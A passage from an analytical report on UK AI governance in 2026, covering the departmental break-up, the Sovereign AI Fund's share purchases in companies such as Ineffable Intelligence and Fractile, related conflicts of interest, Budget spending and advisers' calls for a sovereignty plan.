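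But Reynolds also has to attract foreign investment, and blocking an American purchase would make that harder. The Act allows him to consider only national security, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether he had considered anything else. The profit on the shares would tempt him much less, since the bank would earn only about £15 million even if Ineffable's value doubled.

The break-up did reduce another conflict. DSIT had been responsible both for investing in Ineffable and for testing advanced AI systems. Those jobs now seem to belong to different departments, though the separation is incomplete while Narayan is a minister in both.

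### The argument over the break-up

Ministers defended the change by saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments that deal with industry, culture and public services. DSIT also had low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important policy areas, according to Gavin Freeguard, founder of the think tank State of the Future (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

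Burnham also took steps that suggested AI still mattered to him. He let Narayan attend Cabinet, though not as a full member, and set up an AI Taskforce to direct the government's overall strategy. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former science minister and chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*.

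Critics worried more about confusion than about a loss of status. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* quotes Chi Onwurah's warning that the change risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas" and overloading departments without the capacity to manage them. Ball thought Burnham might have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp, and was unsure how much of it Narayan would run. The Institute of Directors, a business group, said in *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* that it did not know whom ministers had consulted.

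Others expected long delays. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reports that Lord Tarassenko, the Turing Institute adviser who had argued for a British model, told the Lords that such reorganisations take 12 months and asked for reassurance about the Sovereign AI Unit. Seven weeks after the break-up, some policy areas still had no department, though ministers expected to assign them by the end of September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

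Delay could harm a venture fund, because a popular company will not hold a funding round open while officials wait to learn who they will report to. The fund nevertheless kept investing. It announced a new holding eight days after the fact sheet, although it must have negotiated most of that deal under DSIT. A second investment in November is better evidence that the fund could still act. Its investment committee makes its own decisions up to a set limit, so the fund could probably keep investing without waiting for new ministers to approve each deal.

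### The August competition and the October Budget

John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, launched the first public contracts for AI start-ups on 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. DSIT had proposed the scheme in the spring. It then planned to spend £96 million between July 2026 and March 2030, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The final total is £100 million, enough for 20 projects at the planned maximum of £5 million each.

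The UK government designed the competitions for companies too small to win ordinary public contracts. Departments often reject bidders that lack a certain turnover, cash reserve or track record. The competitions drop those requirements, and the government can pay some of the money in advance so that a company doesn't have to borrow to do the work.

The money is for technology that is past early research and ready for testing in real conditions, which rules out Ineffable for now. Callosum is a much better candidate, because one of the first competitions is for more efficient ways to run AI computing. The Sovereign AI team will help judge the bids, so it could assess a company in which its own fund owns shares. Published criteria and independent experts offer some protection. The government did not say in its announcement whether staff who manage a holding would stand aside.

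Four days before Healey's first Budget, the government promised the Sovereign AI Fund another £60 million for buying shares (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That increases the original £500 million by 12%, to £560 million. Sovereign AI gives its size as "£600M+", which may include money from other programmes.

The fund will use some of the £60 million to enter a sixth field, physical AI, which covers robots, self-driving vehicles and AI systems that run factories, energy networks and deliveries. This fits Burnham's talk of reindustrialisation, and Britain already has companies in the field, such as Wayve. But Matt Clifford asked for "concentrated bets" in his 2025 plan, and the fund is spreading its money rather widely by making £10 million investments across six fields. The new £60 million would pay for six investments of that size.

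Most of the Budget's AI money went to security. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the whole package at more than £700 million. The five largest security items add up to £455 million:

| Security spending in the Budget's AI package | Amount |
|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and developing medical defences | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
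| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Unit for dealing with rogue AI agents | £40 million |

The AI Security Institute's increase alone was twice what the Sovereign AI Fund received. The package also shows how hard it is to avoid foreign AI. Narayan said Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientists may well need the best models for such work, but if they build their methods around these models, an order like the American one of June 2026 would interrupt research meant to protect the country.

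### What the fund has bought

The fund had at least six equity holdings by December 2026.

| Company | Announced | Field | Funding round | Bank named as an investor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | software that lets different chips work together | seed, $100 million | no |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | AI that learns from its own experience | seed, $1.1 billion | yes |
| Isomorphic Labs | by 20 May | drug discovery | size not given | no |
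| CuspAI (probably) | by 30 July | design of new materials | size not given | no |
| Olix | 30 July | chips for running AI models | at least 100 million ("nine-figure") | no |
| Fractile | 11 November | chips for running AI models | Series C, over £500 million | yes |

The fourth entry is an inference. The government called Olix the fund's fifth equity holding when it announced the investment, but had publicly named only three others. The documents about Suzanne Ashman's interests that leaked in December identified the Cambridge company CuspAI as another start-up the fund had backed.

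Every one of these rounds of known size was worth at least $100 million, and investors valued Ineffable at about £3.8 billion before it had a product. Officials often describe the fund as an early-stage investor, and two of the rounds were called seed rounds, but the companies it has invested in are more alike in having raised large sums of private money than in their stage of development. Smaller companies have mostly received computing time. Of the 11 businesses the fund had supported by the end of July, six had received free hours on public supercomputers and no investment.

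Three of the fund's six holdings are in computing infrastructure, including both companies the government has named since July. Two more apply AI to science. Ineffable is the only one trying to build a new kind of general AI system. The fund has not announced a holding in physical AI or in the testing of AI systems.

Chips fit the government's idea of leverage better than a research project does, because other countries could come to depend on them within a few years. "Countries that build chips will build leverage", Narayan said when the fund invested in Olix. But the factories that make the chips are abroad, a weakness ministers accept in their hardware plan.

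The fund joins funding rounds and has not announced leading one. Tech.eu's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) gives an incomplete list of four deals, in rounds totalling €2.3 billion. If the fund invested £10 million in each, it supplied about 2% of the money. Because the fund follows private investors, they decide which companies it can choose from. A chip designer that every venture firm has turned down may need public money more than Olix did, but the fund is unlikely to find it by investing this way.

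Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a stake in at least three of the six companies. It created Isomorphic Labs, Google bought shares in Ineffable, and Alphabet's investment firm CapitalG joined Fractile's funding round. Public money has not prevented the group that bought DeepMind from holding stakes in these companies, although it is only one of several investors in Ineffable and Fractile.

The government's test for a British company is loose enough to allow this. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes the start-ups that the fund supports as "firmly anchored in the UK" because their founders, leaders, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff are there. A company needs to meet only one of these conditions, and none concerns who owns it or its inventions, so DeepMind would have passed throughout the twelve years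 after Google bought it.

### Fractile and Ineffable compared

Fractile designs chips in London and Bristol. Its founder, Walter Goodwin, wants to make inference, the running of trained AI models, faster and cheaper. To produce each word of an answer, a large language model must move billions of numbers from memory to the processor, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for them. Fractile's designs put memory and processing much closer together. The company also works on software and machine learning so that it can fit the chip to the models it will run.

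When Liz Kendall announced the Ineffable investment, she praised Sovereign AI's "really effective partnership" with the British Business Bank, Computer Weekly reported. Fractile is the only other company in which the government has named both as investors.

| | Ineffable Intelligence | Fractile |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | £814 million | over £500 million |
| Valuation | about £3.8 billion | over £5 billion |
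| Part of the company sold in the round | about 22% | about 10% |
| What £10 million would buy | 0.26% | 0.2% or slightly less |
| Private investors include | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google | CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint |
| What it wants to build | a system that discovers new knowledge | chips for running AI models |

The figures for the two stakes are similar, although one company was at the seed stage and the other was raising its Series C. A 0.39% stake in Fractile, the same percentage as the bank holds in Ineffable, would have cost about £20 million. None of the ministers and officials quoted in the Cabinet Office's announcement mentioned how much either public body had invested.

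It is just as doubtful that this round depended on public money. Alphabet's investment firm and two well-known American venture firms also invested, and £10 million would have been no more than 2% of the total. The bank has a clearer reason to invest here than it had at Ineffable, because ministers told it in 2025 to concentrate on companies past the start-up stage.

Fractile could reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology more directly than Ineffable, because public bodies could buy its chips and Ineffable has nothing comparable to sell. The June hardware plan set aside £150 million to buy new kinds of chip for the next national supercomputer, and Fractile and Olix are obvious candidates. An order would give Fractile income and a first large customer, and give British researchers a machine they could use.

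Buying from Fractile would create a new conflict, however, since the state would be choosing a supplier it owns shares in. Officials would also have to compare the chips of two companies that the fund partly owns. Venture firms usually avoid investing in direct rivals, because each company may worry that its plans will reach the other. A government can reasonably invest in both, since it wants at least one British chip designer to succeed and may not mind which. But the fund's staff will need to keep the two companies' information separate, especially if either company negotiates with the supercomputer's buyers.

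The government said more about where Fractile would grow than it had about Ineffable. Reynolds mentioned the company's plans to expand in Bristol, which has many experienced chip engineers. The investment does not require this expansion, as far as anyone has disclosed. The announcement also promised that keeping such companies in Britain would secure British data and direct the economic returns to British workers. Owning shares cannot do either, because Fractile's chips will protect British data only if British data centres install them, and most of the profit on the new shares will go to the private investors who bought them.

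### The fund beside private investment

In its strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), Sovereign AI accepts that it cannot outspend larger economies. The fund is small even compared with private investment in British AI. The strategy puts British AI venture funding in 2025 at $7.9 billion (about £5.9 billion), double the previous year's total. TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund* gives a similar figure of about £6 billion for start-ups in 2025 and reports that by April 2026 they had already raised more than half that amount that year. Ineffable and Fractile have since raised over £1.3 billion between them, so the 2026 total will probably be higher than in 2025.

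If the fund spent its £560 million evenly over the four years of the spending review, it would spend £140 million a year, about 2.4% of private investment in 2025. The true share is lower because much of the £560 million will pay for research, computing and contracts. If at most £218 million of the original money is available for shares, adding all of the £60 million brings the total to at most £278 million. That would be about £70 million a year, or 1.2% of the 2025 figure.

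A fund of this size cannot add much to the overall supply of capital, which was already plentiful in 2026. Its money could matter a great deal to a company raising £5 million in a field that private investors neglect, but the fund has so far announced no equity investment of that kind.

### The October calls for a plan

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, thought the government still lacked a plan for deciding what Britain should build. The council warned in a letter to Narayan, sent in July and published on 19 October, that without urgent action Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology (Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

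According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), the council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence over AI to meet the country's goals, gain economic and public value from it and remain resilient under pressure. It wanted ministers to decide where Britain needs its own capability, where it can accept dependence and where it has a credible chance to lead. It made four recommendations:

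- Map the country's AI infrastructure.
- Make one official responsible for coordinating investment decisions.
- Strengthen skills, research and access to data.
- Test British AI models in public services, including health and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

The council also suggested giving these tests time on national supercomputers and considering an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed.

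Such a plan would force the government to choose among its reasons for owning part of Ineffable, which ministers can now describe as a source of resilience, leadership or profit, depending on the question they are answering. The company has nothing a hospital could use, so it cannot make one more resilient. It could count as an investment in a field where Britain has a chance to lead, and ministers could then judge it by its research results and by how much of the work stays in the country.

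George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, gave a similar warning in a Guardian interview on 10 October. He said Britain should not depend solely on AI systems it cannot inspect or control, or that could be "restricted or even switched off". He thought political or commercial pressures might cut off access when the country needed it, and wanted Britain to have some AI it could use without anyone's permission. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he accepted the institute could not match the budgets of the large AI companies but said it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

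Williamson's institute would benefit from money for such models, and the government, its main funder, had demanded that it change direction. His proposal nevertheless addresses the risk of a cut-off more directly than the investment in Ineffable does.

On the morning of the Budget, Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that the trade body UKAI also wanted a single plan to replace the government's approach, which it considered too fragmented.

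The government appears to have published no formal reply to the council by early December, but some of its decisions overlap with the advice. The August competitions will test British products in the health service and the armed forces, and the Budget funded chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester to develop talent. Ministers did not announce a map of the country's dependencies or a commitment to the Turing Institute's model. No one seems to have the coordinating job the council described. Vallance directs overall strategy, Reynolds controls AI investment, and the fund's committee and the bank each choose their own companies.
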